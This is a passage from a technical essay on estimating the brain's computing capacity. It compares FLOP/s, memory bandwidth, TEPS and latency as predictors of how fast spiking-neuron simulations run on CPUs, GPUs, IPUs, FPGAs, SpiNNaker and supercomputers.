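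AI Impacts' price forecast relied on the same ratio. There were too few TEPS measurements to show a long-term trend, so AI Impacts used the growth rate of FLOP/s per dollar instead. Most of the later machines in the table deliver far fewer TEPS per FLOP/s than the 2014 sample, which may be one reason the forecast was too optimistic.

### Would evolution have balanced the two?

Christiano also suggests reasoning from the trade-offs that evolution faced. A brain, like a chip, has limited energy and space, so using more for communication leaves less for computation. But computing units sit idle if too little data reaches them, and moving more data is less useful if there is too little computation to process it. If evolution balanced the two sensibly, we should be able to learn something about how much the brain computes from how much it communicates.

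To make this precise, one needs a production function, a formula for the performance that each combination of the two resources yields. Christiano would start with something like logarithmic returns, where every doubling of a resource adds the same amount of performance. If both resources matter equally, the formula is

performance = log(communication) + log(computation)

Suppose a designer has 100 units of energy and gives 50 each to communication and computation. Moving 25 units from communication to computation halves communication but raises computation by only 50 percent, so performance changes by log(0.5 × 1.5) = log(0.75), which is a loss. Under this formula, the best split is 50/50.

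If one resource matters more than the other, the best split is uneven. Christiano argues that 50/50 is still reasonable for a wide range of production functions, because it supplies at least half of the ideal amount of each resource. If the ideal were 90 units for communication and 10 for computation, an even split would supply 56 percent of the ideal communication and five times the ideal computation. With diminishing returns, half the ideal amount of a resource usually gives more than half the benefit.

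This is good advice for a designer who doesn't know the ideal split, but it is weaker evidence about brains. Evolution did not require a split fixed in advance, and if a 90 to 10 split worked better, natural selection could have produced it.

How the brain splits its energy between computation and communication is also unclear. Christiano concedes that there aren't really two separate budgets. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Howarth and colleagues (2012) that spikes use 16 percent of the cortex's energy and synaptic processes 44 percent. If synapses compute and spikes communicate, about a quarter of their combined energy goes to communication. But synapses also pass signals from one neuron to the next, and if that counts as communication too, almost nothing is left for computation.

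Even if we knew how the brain splits its energy between communication and computation, we could not determine its FLOP/s without knowing how much energy each operation takes. According to Christiano, current supercomputers spend comparable amounts of energy on communication and computation. If the brain does the same, and matches a V100's ratio of 100 FLOP/s for each byte per second of memory bandwidth, its 10^11 bytes per second would correspond to 10^13 FLOP/s. But if computation takes 1,000 times less energy relative to communication in neurons than in a V100, the same even split gives 10^16 FLOP/s.

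The balance between computation and communication differs among computers too. Christiano notes that traditional processors (CPUs) did less computation per unit of communication than the GPUs now used for AI, and that applying their ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate. He attributes this partly to the needs of programmers, who find it easier to write software when a program can use anything in memory without planning how the data will move. Evolution did not face this constraint. The best balance also depends on the task. Removing most of a GPU's arithmetic units would cause almost no loss of speed on HPCG but would make it much slower on Linpack. Carlsmith lists differences between tasks, changes in technology and the different constraints on evolution and engineers as open problems for the whole method.

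The balance argument is more useful against extreme estimates. Carlsmith considers a brain that performs the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with the communication Christiano describes. It would perform 10^9 FLOP for every byte it sends over short distances, ten million times the V100's ratio. Evolution could apparently have produced a better brain by shifting some energy and space from computation to communication, which counts against the estimate. This objection is much weaker if the brain's computation uses so little energy and space that reducing it would free little of either.

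Christiano thinks that the brain could in theory compute using very few resources per operation, but that computers might still match its performance by communicating more. Under the equal-weight formula above, a computer with ten times the brain's communication would need only a tenth of the brain's computation to match it. A V100 has that advantage over short distances, so with 10^14 FLOP/s it would match a brain that performs 10^15. This substitution has a limit, because the computer still has to perform the operations a task requires.

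## What limits the speed of simulated neural circuits?

Researchers have simulated the same small piece of cortex on many kinds of computer, so the measures can be checked against actual running times. Neither FLOP/s nor memory bandwidth reliably predicts these times. The fastest graphics card in the comparison, an RTX 4090, used about 0.03 percent of its peak FLOP/s, and fetching the synapses took about 2 percent of its memory bandwidth. Latency accounts for much of the running time, because processors wait for single items from memory and then for each other.

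### The cortical microcircuit

The piece of cortex is the square millimetre that Schöfmann and colleagues simulated, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Potjans and Diesmann published the model, known as the cortical microcircuit, in 2014. It treats each neuron as a point neuron, a single unit without branches. The program connects them at random, with probabilities taken from anatomical studies. Random spikes or a constant current stand in for input from the rest of the brain.

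*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this microcircuit model became the standard benchmark for brain simulation. To save computation, earlier models often gave each neuron too few synapses, and nobody could be sure how this affected the network's behaviour. The microcircuit has a natural density of connections, and at first simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. A benchmark result counts only if the simulated neurons fire at the right rates and with the right irregularity and correlations.

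The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, which is computing time divided by the biological time simulated. A real-time factor of 0.05 means the simulation runs 20 times faster than biology. With 247,000 spikes per simulated second and 3,880 synapses per spike, the microcircuit has about 9.6 × 10^8 synaptic events per simulated second. This is roughly one hundred-thousandth of the middle of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain.

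### One step of the simulation

The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The shortest synaptic delays are also 0.1 milliseconds, so a spike can affect another neuron in the very next step, and the processors have to exchange spikes 10,000 times per simulated second. Each step has four phases:

1. **Update.** The program calculates every neuron's new voltage and checks whether it has crossed the threshold for a spike.
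2. **Collocate.** It gathers the identity numbers of the neurons that fired into compact lists.
3. **Communicate.** The processors send each other these lists.
4. **Deliver.** Each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and adds their strengths to the inputs of the receiving neurons.

Most of the arithmetic the model requires is in the update. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* gives the equations, which in simplified form are

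new voltage = 0.99 × voltage + 0.00036 × current

new current = 0.82 × current + arriving spikes + outside input

Updating each neuron takes about eight operations, including a multiplication to scale the outside input and a comparison with the threshold, or 620,000 per step for the whole network. Only about 25 neurons fire in an average step, causing 96,000 synaptic events that each take one addition. Updating neurons therefore accounts for about 87 percent of the arithmetic, and delivering spikes accounts for the rest. Together they need about 7 × 10^9 FLOP per simulated second, which an RTX 4090 could in theory perform in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

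The update goes through the neurons in order, so the processor can easily load the next ones in advance, but delivery jumps around in memory. Each neuron has a buffer with one slot for every future step in which a spike might arrive, and the program adds each synapse's strength to the right slot of the right neuron. A sender's synapses can sit next to each other in memory, but the neurons they lead to are scattered. If the longest delay is 60 steps and each slot takes 4 bytes, the buffers fill about 19 megabytes, and the 96,000 additions land almost anywhere in them.

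### Waiting for memory

Ordinary processors keep recently used data in caches, small on-chip memories near the cores. When a core needs data that are not in its cache (a cache miss), it may have to wait for external memory. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) studied this effect on a server with two 64-core AMD processors. They ran the microcircuit with NEST, a widely used simulation program, and reached a real-time factor of 0.67 with all 128 cores.

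On this server, each group of four cores shares a large cache. In one experiment, Kurth and colleagues added threads (streams of instructions, each running on its own core) so that as few as possible shared a cache. Up to 32 threads, each had a cache to itself. When they added the 33rd, two threads had to share, and the whole simulation slowed down abruptly. The extra core raised the available FLOP/s by 3 percent and left the memory bandwidth unchanged, so neither measure would have predicted the slowdown. It probably happened because all threads have to finish a step before the next one can begin, so two threads slowed by sharing a cache can delay all the others.

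The server's power use also suggests that its cores spent much of their time waiting. Running 64 threads spread over both processors added 390 watts to the idle power, but running all 128 cores added only 330 watts. Kurth and colleagues think the cores may have waited longer for memory when all 128 were running. When they packed 64 threads onto one processor, 43 percent of cache accesses missed, compared with 25 percent when they spread the threads over both.

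Better code can reduce this waiting on the same hardware. In *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021) rewrote the part of NEST that delivers spikes. They tested it on a simpler random network that grows with the machine, with 125,000 neurons for each process (a separately running copy of the program, two to a server). In the existing code, a thread read one synapse, added its strength to the receiving neuron's buffer and moved on to the next synapse. It often had to wait for the buffer to arrive from memory. The problem got worse on larger machines, where each thread holds only a few of any neuron's synapses and so also has to jump to a different part of the synapse list after every few additions.

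Pronold and colleagues made two main changes:

- The thread reads 16 synapses in a row and notes where the receiving neurons' buffers are. It asks the processor to load all 16 buffers in advance (prefetching), and only then does the additions.
- It handles spikes in groups of 16 as well, looking up where each neuron's synapses begin and how many there are before it delivers any of the spikes.

The waits then overlap instead of coming one after another. Together with an earlier reorganisation of the code, these changes cut the total simulation time by 43 percent with two processes and by 49 percent with 512. The computers had the same FLOP/s and memory bandwidth as before, and the new code contained extra instructions. With 1,024 processes the reduction fell to 28 percent, because exchanging spikes between processes took more time than delivering them.

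The gains also depended on the processor. On a cluster with newer Intel chips, grouping the spikes saved up to 20 percent, but prefetching the buffers did not help and sometimes made the program slower. Pronold and colleagues suspect that the newer chips already loaded the right data in time. Cremonesi and colleagues had suggested, based on a mathematical model, that such techniques could not effectively hide the delays. They identified network latency and memory bandwidth as the worst bottlenecks in large simulations, and irregular access as the reason that bandwidth runs out. So bandwidth can matter a great deal, but how much of it a program can use depends on how well the program and chip handle latency.

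### Memory next to the cores

Schöfmann and colleagues avoided external memory. They used the Bow IPU, an AI chip from the British company Graphcore with 1,472 cores. Each core has 624 kilobytes of on-chip memory and can read any part of it in six clock cycles, about three billionths of a second. Four of these chips, the smallest number that could hold the network, ran it 22.7 times faster than biology, compared with about 20 times for the previous record.

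The main difficulty was getting spikes to the right cores. Schöfmann and colleagues divided the neurons twice, into 16 source groups for sending spikes and 368 target groups for receiving them. This gives 16 × 368 = 5,888 combinations, one for each core on the four chips. A core stores only the synapses that run from its source group to its target group, so each spike has to go to just 368 cores. This arrangement requires more arithmetic, because sixteen cores each add up part of a neuron's input. Combining these partial sums takes about 1.2 million additions per step, twice as many operations as the update. Even so, the program used less than one percent of the chips' peak FLOP/s.

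Updating the neurons took the least time of the four phases, and delivering spikes took the most. Many chips can process several numbers stored next to each other with one instruction, which speeds up the update. Delivery adds to numbers scattered across memory, so each thread has to do the additions one at a time.

The work is also divided unevenly among the threads. The four chips run 35,328 threads, which handle an average of 2.7 synaptic events each per step, but the busiest thread in a typical step handles about 18, according to a simulation of the workload. The cores synchronise after every operation, so nearly all of them wait for the busiest one. Using more source groups would give each thread fewer spikes to look up, but would spread the synaptic events even less evenly. Sixteen groups was the best compromise.

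The simulation ran more slowly on eight IPUs than on four, although eight have twice the FLOP/s, on-chip memory and on-chip bandwidth. On eight, it ran at most 15.6 times faster than biology. The neurons need so little computation that sharing it among more cores saved less time than the extra communication added. Using shorter, 16-bit synaptic strengths did not speed up the simulation either, because the program had to rearrange the numbers before using them, which cancelled out the gain.

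The four chips used 11,362 joules to simulate 15 minutes. The energy per synaptic event is

11,362 J ÷ (222.6 × 10^6 spikes × 3,880 synapses) ≈ 1.3 × 10^-8 J

or 13 nanojoules. The run took about 40 seconds, so the chips drew roughly 290 watts together. This does not include the host computer. The previous record holder used 48 nanojoules per event, but that figure includes external memory and other parts of the circuit boards, so the real difference in efficiency is probably smaller than it looks. For the brain, Senk and colleagues give a range of 19 to 760 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per synaptic event, which is 17,000 to 700,000 times less than the IPUs needed.

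### Four graphics cards, two programs

In *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*, Golosio, Villamar and colleagues (2023) ran the microcircuit on four NVIDIA chips with two programs, GeNN and NEST GPU. Each program stays the same from chip to chip, so the hardware can be compared fairly. The peak FLOP/s in the table are for 32-bit arithmetic and equal the number of cores times the clock speed times two operations per core per cycle. The bandwidths are NVIDIA's specifications. The NEST GPU times are for runs with a constant current as outside input.

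| Chip | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Clock (GHz) | Real-time factor, GeNN | Real-time factor, NEST GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4090 | 82.6 | 1.01 | 2.52 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| A100 | 19.5 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| V100 | 15.7 | 0.90 | 1.53 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 13.4 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

With GeNN, chips with higher peak FLOP/s ran faster, but the differences in speed were much smaller than the differences in FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 has six times the peak FLOP/s of the RTX 2080 Ti but ran 2.6 times as fast. Speed did not follow the order of memory bandwidth. The A100 has the most bandwidth but took twice as long as the RTX 4090.

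Neither FLOP/s nor memory bandwidth predicted how fast the four chips ran NEST GPU. The RTX 2080 Ti has the lowest FLOP/s and the lowest bandwidth but was the second fastest, and the A100 was the slowest. When NEST GPU had to generate random input spikes instead of using a constant current, the three older chips took almost the same time, although the A100 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the RTX 2080 Ti.

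The order in the last column matches the order of the chips' clock speeds. A faster clock speeds up operations that must run one after another, while more cores help only if there is enough work to divide among them. Golosio and colleagues also attribute the RTX 4090's lead in NEST GPU to its clock speed. They were surprised that the A100 was slower than the V100 because they believed the A100 had the faster clock, but their hardware table lists its clock as the slower of the two. Clock speed doesn't explain every result, since it would also make the A100 the slowest chip with GeNN, which it isn't. And with only four chips, an irrelevant measure would produce the right order by chance one time in 24.

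### Processors, FPGAs and SpiNNaker

The differences are larger between machines of different kinds. The systems below include neuroAIx and SpiNNaker. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues built neuroAIx in Aachen (*neuroAIx-Framework*, 2023). It connects 35 boards that carry FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure for a particular task, and it held the speed record before the IPUs. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, has many small, slow processor cores that exchange spikes over a special network.

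The FLOP/s figures are again peaks for 32-bit arithmetic. Both these and the bandwidths follow from the manufacturers' specifications. The bandwidths are for external memory, except for the IPUs, where they are for on-chip memory.

| System | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Speed relative to biology | Synaptic events per second per chip (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
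| 24 Intel Xeon processors (12 servers) | 23 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 16 |
| 576 SpiNNaker chips | 0 | about 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 AMD EPYC processors (1 server) | 8.2 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 720 |
| 4 AMD EPYC processors (2 servers) | 16 | 0.82 | 1.9 | 450 |
| RTX 4090 | 83 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3,500 |
| neuroAIx (35 FPGAs) | depends on configuration | about 1.0 | 20 | 550 |
| 4 IPUs | 350 | 260 | 22.7 | 5,400 |
| 8 IPUs | 700 | 520 | 15.6 | 1,900 |

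SpiNNaker is the clearest case where FLOP/s fails as a measure of simulation speed. Its cores have no floating-point hardware and calculate with 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Its peak is therefore zero FLOP/s, yet it simulates the microcircuit in real time. Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) found in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* that its results can be about as accurate as NEST's.

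Memory bandwidth predicts the relative speed of one pair of machines well. The RTX 4090 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the single AMD server and ran 2.5 times as fast, although it has ten times the FLOP/s. But neuroAIx has about as much external bandwidth as the RTX 4090 and ran more than five times as fast. The four IPUs have about 260 times the bandwidth of neuroAIx and ran only about 11 percent faster. Part of the problem is that on-chip and external bandwidth are hard to compare, but combining them in one measure would not explain why eight IPUs are slower than four.

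The Intel cluster was slower than either its FLOP/s or its memory bandwidth would predict. It has nearly three times the FLOP/s of the single AMD server and four times the bandwidth, but it took 3.7 times as long. The AMD server ran a newer version of NEST, which accounts for some of the difference. Kurth and colleagues also point out that communication between servers slowed the older Intel system. Expanding it from 3 servers to 12 made the simulation less than twice as fast.

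FLOP/s predicts simulation speed slightly better overall than memory bandwidth does, even though nearly all of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. Among the conventional processors, the graphics card and the IPUs, the number of synaptic events per peak FLOP varies about tenfold, while the number per byte of bandwidth varies more than a hundredfold. This is probably because newer chips tend to have larger caches, faster clocks and more cores as well as more FLOP/s. Senk and colleagues found that the speed of CPUs and GPUs on this benchmark rose roughly with the square of the reduction in transistor size, as expected if speed depends on how many transistors fit on a chip. SpiNNaker and the FPGA systems were much faster than this trend predicts. SpiNNaker's 130-nanometre chips matched the speed of conventional chips made with a process about ten times finer.

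Software can matter as much as a new generation of hardware. Van Albada and colleagues' first version of the microcircuit on SpiNNaker ran 20 times slower than biology on six boards. In *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) made it 20 times faster, reaching real time on twelve boards of the same chips, mainly by dividing the work among the cores differently. On the V100, Knight and Nowotny (2018) measured a real-time factor of 1.84 with an early version of GeNN in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*. Golosio and colleagues got 0.65 from the same type of chip five years later. The older run also recorded every spike, which probably explains some of the difference.

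The amount of data a simulation needs also varies. A system of IBM FPGA boards calculates its synapses, as Izhikevich's program did, and runs the microcircuit four times faster than biology. Senk and colleagues note that the usual accuracy tests would not detect a program that gave all synapses between two groups of neurons the same strength. Such a program would need far less memory and bandwidth, but it could not simulate learning.

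### How short can a step get?

To simulate the circuit 20 times faster than biology, a computer has to complete each step in 5 microseconds. The four IPUs take 4.4 microseconds, the RTX 4090 takes 27, and the single AMD server takes 67. Many researchers, mainly to study learning over simulated days or weeks, want to run simulations 100 times faster than biology, which would limit each step to 1 microsecond.

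Fixed delays take up much of this time. Sending a message between servers takes about 5 microseconds over an older version of InfiniBand, a common supercomputer network, and about 0.5 over a modern one. A GPU has a delay of its own, because the main processor has to start each piece of work on it separately. Senk and colleagues cite a minimum of 2.5 microseconds per start, measured on an NVIDIA server. GeNN needs four starts per step:

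4 × 2.5 microseconds = 10 microseconds per step

The delay in each step limits GeNN to about ten times faster than biology, whatever the GPU's FLOP/s or memory bandwidth. If the delay is the same on the RTX 4090, it already takes up more than a third of each step.

A GPU also has little other work to switch to while it waits for memory. The microcircuit has 96,000 synaptic events per step, fewer than six for each of the RTX 4090's 16,384 cores. The program can't start the next step early, because the spikes in that step depend on the results of the current one.

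neuroAIx reached its speed largely by shortening such delays. Its FPGAs fetch synapses directly from external memory before they are needed, without going through a processor core, and extra cables between distant boards reduce the number of stops a spike makes on its way. BrainScaleS, a machine built in Heidelberg, goes further and gives each simulated neuron its own analogue electronic circuit. The voltages in these circuits change continuously, so there are no steps and the neurons need no floating-point arithmetic. It runs 10,000 times faster than biology, but so far only with a reduced version of the microcircuit, because the full network does not fit.

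### Synaptic events and traversed edges

Graph500, the benchmark that measures TEPS, depends on scattered memory access and communication, as neural simulation does. Its results are mostly for large machines, so it is difficult to test directly whether TEPS is a better guide to the speed of the systems above, but rates per chip are easy to compare. In the record Graph500 run, each H100 achieved 50 billion TEPS, 9 times the rate of synaptic events on one of the four IPUs and 14 times the rate on the RTX 4090. If the Graph500 program skipped 90 percent of its edges, each H100 inspected about 5 billion per second, close to the IPU's 5.4 billion. The agreement is partly luck, because H100s in another system reached only 12 billion TEPS each, and IPUs in the group of eight handled only 1.9 billion events per second each.

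The gap is much larger for small graphs. The Tianhe-HNU server reached 1,845 billion TEPS on a graph of 1.07 billion edges, while the AMD server handled 1.4 billion synaptic events per second in a network with 300 million synapses. The Graph500 rate is about 1,300 times higher, although both machines are single servers with conventional processor cores and the networks differ in size by less than a factor of four. Skipped edges might account for a factor of ten of this difference.

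Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the work is divided. A Graph500 search covers the whole graph in a few large rounds, with many millions of edges available to work on at once. The microcircuit needs 10,000 rounds per simulated second, each with only 96,000 synaptic events. At Tianhe-HNU's rate, 96,000 edges would take 0.05 microseconds, which is less time than a typical server needs to fetch one item from external memory. No server could finish a step that quickly, so a server's TEPS score is a poor guide to how fast it could run the microcircuit.

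## Does the limit change with more detailed neurons or with a whole brain?

The cortical microcircuit is so small that fixed delays and scattered memory access take up much of each simulation step. In larger simulations, memory bandwidth can be the limit when the simulated network fills a machine's memory, and communication latency dominates when the network is spread thinly over thousands of machines. Arithmetic matters most for neurons modelled in great detail, but even the largest recent simulations, detailed or not, have used only 1 or 2 percent of their machines' peak FLOP/s.

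### Three kinds of simulated neuron

Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, calculated how hardware would limit three published simulations:

- The Brunel model has point neurons with current-based synapses. Each arriving spike adds a fixed amount of current to the receiving neuron.
- The Simplified model has point neurons with conductance-based synapses. A spike opens channels in the neuron's membrane, and the current through them depends on the neuron's voltage at that moment.
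- The Reconstructed model has conductance-based synapses and branching neurons. The program divides each neuron into many short compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels.

For each loop in a program, Cremonesi and Schürmann estimated how long an Intel server processor with 18 threads would spend on arithmetic and on moving data between external memory, the caches and the arithmetic units. Their method resembles the roofline model but includes every level of cache. They used a second formula to estimate the time for communication between machines, based on the size of the messages and the network's latency. They checked the predicted running times against benchmarks, but aimed to identify bottlenecks rather than to make exact predictions.

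In the first case, neurons fill one machine's memory, and the program is assumed to read all its data from external memory at every step. All three models then use more than 90 percent of the memory bandwidth before all the threads are busy, so the remaining threads add little speed.

The two conductance-based models run out of memory bandwidth early and at similar numbers of threads, although only one of them has branching neurons. The current-based model needs more threads to reach that limit. With conductance-based synapses, the program updates the synaptic variables at every step, whether or not a spike arrives, and does little arithmetic on each number it reads. With current-based synapses, it spends more than 60 percent of its time delivering spikes. Cremonesi and Schürmann therefore conclude that how quickly bandwidth runs out depends more on the type of synapse than on the neuron's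 shape.

The shape still greatly affects the amount of data. The table shows the memory traffic for one neuron and how many neurons one processor can simulate in real time.

| Model | Memory traffic per simulated second | Neurons in real time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brunel | 8 megabytes | 39,000 |
| Simplified | 130 megabytes | 790 |
| Reconstructed | 59 gigabytes | 4 |

Simulating one branching neuron in real time would take 59 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so an H100 has enough for 57. Simulating 86 billion of them would take the bandwidth of 1.5 billion H100s.

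The real-time figures in the last column assume that the program reduces memory traffic by calculating several steps each time it reads a neuron's data. This method doesn't help the Simplified model, whose shortest delay is only one step long. Memory bandwidth alone determines that model's speed.

These predictions differ greatly from the microcircuit results, where fetching the synapses took only about 2 percent of an RTX 4090's bandwidth. The main reason is probably the amount of work per step. A machine full of neurons can request many independent pieces of data at once, so it can keep its memory busy. In the microcircuit simulation, each of the card's cores processes only a few synaptic events before all the cores have to wait for the next step.

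### Many machines

On a small cluster with full memories, faster memory would help all three models and a faster network would not. The reverse is true on a large cluster, because every machine has to wait for the others' spikes before it can continue. Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that the latency of this exchange eventually takes up most of the running time. Network bandwidth is never the main limit in their calculations.

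Latency becomes the limit sooner when each process holds fewer neurons. With 100,000 neurons per process, each of the three models runs at a nearly constant speed as the network and the cluster grow together. With few neurons per process, the processes soon spend more time waiting than computing. This waiting also narrows the speed differences between the models. On small clusters the Brunel model runs roughly 10,000 times as fast as the Reconstructed model, but on large ones the advantage can shrink to less than tenfold.

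A higher firing rate makes bandwidth matter more again, because the machines exchange spikes just as often but send more of them each time. Within the normal biological range, the firing rate hardly matters for the Reconstructed model, because the program mostly updates compartments and synapses, which it does whether or not the neurons fire.

Measurements from a more recent simulation support the distinction between network latency and network bandwidth. When Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on LineShine, the average message between processes contained only 357 bytes. A network link needs messages of several kilobytes to approach its full bandwidth. Feng and colleagues estimate that messages this small would use about 4.4 percent of that bandwidth, so increasing it would speed up this traffic very little.

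Their program therefore combines messages going in the same direction and forwards them in stages. It also uses the time a spike would take to travel through a real brain. The average delay in the model is 76 steps, so most messages can travel while the processors are calculating. Compared with standard communication routines, this made the whole simulation 59 to 262 percent faster on the same hardware.

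Communication can be hidden behind calculation only while each node has enough to calculate. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes for the whole-brain model, from 4,608 to 18,432, they got 94 percent of the ideal speed-up. For a model half the size, an eightfold increase to the same 18,432 nodes gave only 71 percent, because each node had too little to calculate while messages were in transit.

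### When does arithmetic become the limit?

Cremonesi and Schürmann also calculated how fast the models would run if all their data fitted into the processor's smallest and fastest cache. Arithmetic would then be the main limit for all three. The Brunel model would run 34 times as fast as it does from external memory, the Simplified model 6.6 times and the Reconstructed model only 2.4 times.

The Reconstructed model gains least because the equations for its ion channels and synapses contain exponential functions, each of which takes many arithmetic operations. Waiting for external memory accounts for about 60 percent of the model's running time, and most of the rest goes to arithmetic and to moving data between caches. A FLOP/s estimate that ignores memory would therefore be wrong by a much smaller factor for detailed neurons than for the simplest ones. The calculation is partly hypothetical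 because a single branching neuron is too large for the smallest cache.

A simulation of the mouse cortex shows how much arithmetic detailed neurons need. The Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications led the project, which ran in 2025 on Fugaku. The model has about 9 million branching neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Feng and colleagues give its estimated speed as 7.31 petaFLOP/s on 145,728 nodes. If both figures describe the same run, each neuron needed

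7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 s ÷ (9 × 10^6 neurons) ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per simulated second

Simulating a human brain with 86 billion such neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, far above the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Despite all this arithmetic, the simulation reached only about 1.4 percent of Fugaku's peak, less than half of what the machine achieves on HPCG. One likely reason is that, with 48 cores per node, there were only about 1.3 neurons per core. Adding nodes would have helped little unless the program could split single neurons among cores, which is hard to do efficiently because a neuron's compartments depend on each other.

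A deep network that imitates a neuron can use the hardware much more efficiently. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cortical neuron, nearly the same as the estimate for the neurons simulated on Fugaku. At one prediction per millisecond, each prediction takes 2 × 10^7 FLOP. If each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, the network has about 10^7 weights, which take up 20 megabytes at 16 bits each.

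If every neuron had its own set of weights, a computer would have to read 20 megabytes per neuron every millisecond, and an H100 would have enough bandwidth to simulate about 170 neurons in real time. But if many neurons of the same type shared one set, it could read each weight once and use it for all of them. With more than about 300 neurons sharing a set, the H100's arithmetic becomes the limit, and its 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for up to 50,000 neurons. At that rate, simulating a whole brain would take about two million H100s. This estimate leaves out the memory traffic for synapses and intermediate results, and sharing works only if the neurons are similar enough for one network to imitate them all.

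Simulating more compartments per neuron adds data as well as operations, so the ratio of operations to data may change little. More detailed neurons therefore make arithmetic the limit only if the program can reuse the data it fetches.

### Simulations the size of a brain

Izhikevich's 2005 simulation is the most extreme example of doing more arithmetic to save memory, because it regenerated its connections at every step instead of storing them. By his own account, he simulated 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors, and one second of activity took 50 days, which is about 4.3 million times slower than biology.

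Later simulations on much larger machines came far closer to biological speed.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| Human brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 V100s | 15 |
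| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million (branching) | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not stated |

Software and network structure account for part of the progress. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists two simulations on Japan's K computer. The first had 11.1 trillion synapses and took 2,481 seconds of computing per simulated second on 82,944 nodes. The later one had 24.5 trillion synapses but took 322 seconds per simulated second on 63,504 nodes. The comparison is rough because the first network's firing rate is unknown. Connections in the second network depended on the distance between neurons, which can reduce the number of spikes that have to travel far.

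Lu and colleagues' own simulation, the 2023 human brain in the table, used point neurons and steps of one millisecond. They conclude that memory access, communication and memory size limited the simulation, rather than computation. Each GPU had a theoretical peak of about 9 teraFLOP/s, but reached only 0.15 teraFLOP/s (less than 2 percent) while calculating synaptic currents and 2 to 3 gigaFLOP/s (about 0.03 percent) while adding up arriving spikes.

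To test the effect of communication, they built a second network with the same number of neurons and synapses per neuron, but connected each small region only to its two neighbours. At the same firing rate and on the same 1,000 GPUs, it ran much faster than the network with realistic wiring. The two networks need about the same amount of arithmetic and synapse data, so neither FLOP/s nor memory bandwidth would have predicted the difference.

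Counting synaptic events would not have predicted the running times either. At an average of 7 spikes per second, simulating one second of the full brain took 65 seconds. At 30 spikes per second, it took only 119 seconds, despite more than four times as many synaptic events. The same GPUs thus handled about 5 trillion events per second at the lower firing rate and 12 trillion at the higher one. Much of the time evidently goes to work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes, such as updating the neurons.

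*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) provides another measure of how much communication slows a simulation. The team simulated 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, modelling one square millimetre of each area on its own V100. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. With an earlier version of the same program, a single V100 runs the microcircuit, also one square millimetre of cortex, 1.6 times faster than real time. The macaque areas have about 2.5 times as many synapses each, which explains only part of the 23-fold difference. Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons, though differences in activity may also contribute here.

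The largest network Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. They estimate that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex has, and 100 trillion synapses. This estimate is an extrapolation, although Futurism reported that researchers had already demonstrated such a network on JUPITER. To test networks larger than it could run, the team had a few GPUs build only their own shares of the network. This shows how much memory each GPU would need, but not how fast the complete simulation would run.

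The LineShine simulation shows most clearly how little of a machine's arithmetic capacity such a network can use. Feng and colleagues sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1.1 percent of the peak of the nodes they used. The whole machine reaches 22.0 petaFLOP/s on HPCG and 2,198 on Linpack, so HPCG was a far better guide to this program's speed. The main phase took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues don't state how much biological time it covered.

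They found that memory limits the delivery of spikes, and they regenerate synapses as Izhikevich did. The program calculates a starting number from the identity of the neuron that fired and other fixed information, and feeds it to a random-number generator. The same starting number always produces the same list of receiving neurons, strengths and delays. LineShine's circuits for multiplying matrices, which would otherwise be mostly idle in a simulation like this, generate the random numbers. In a test on 144 nodes, compressing the index reduced memory use to 65 percent of the original, and regenerating the synapses as well reduced it to 22 percent, with a negligible effect on running time.

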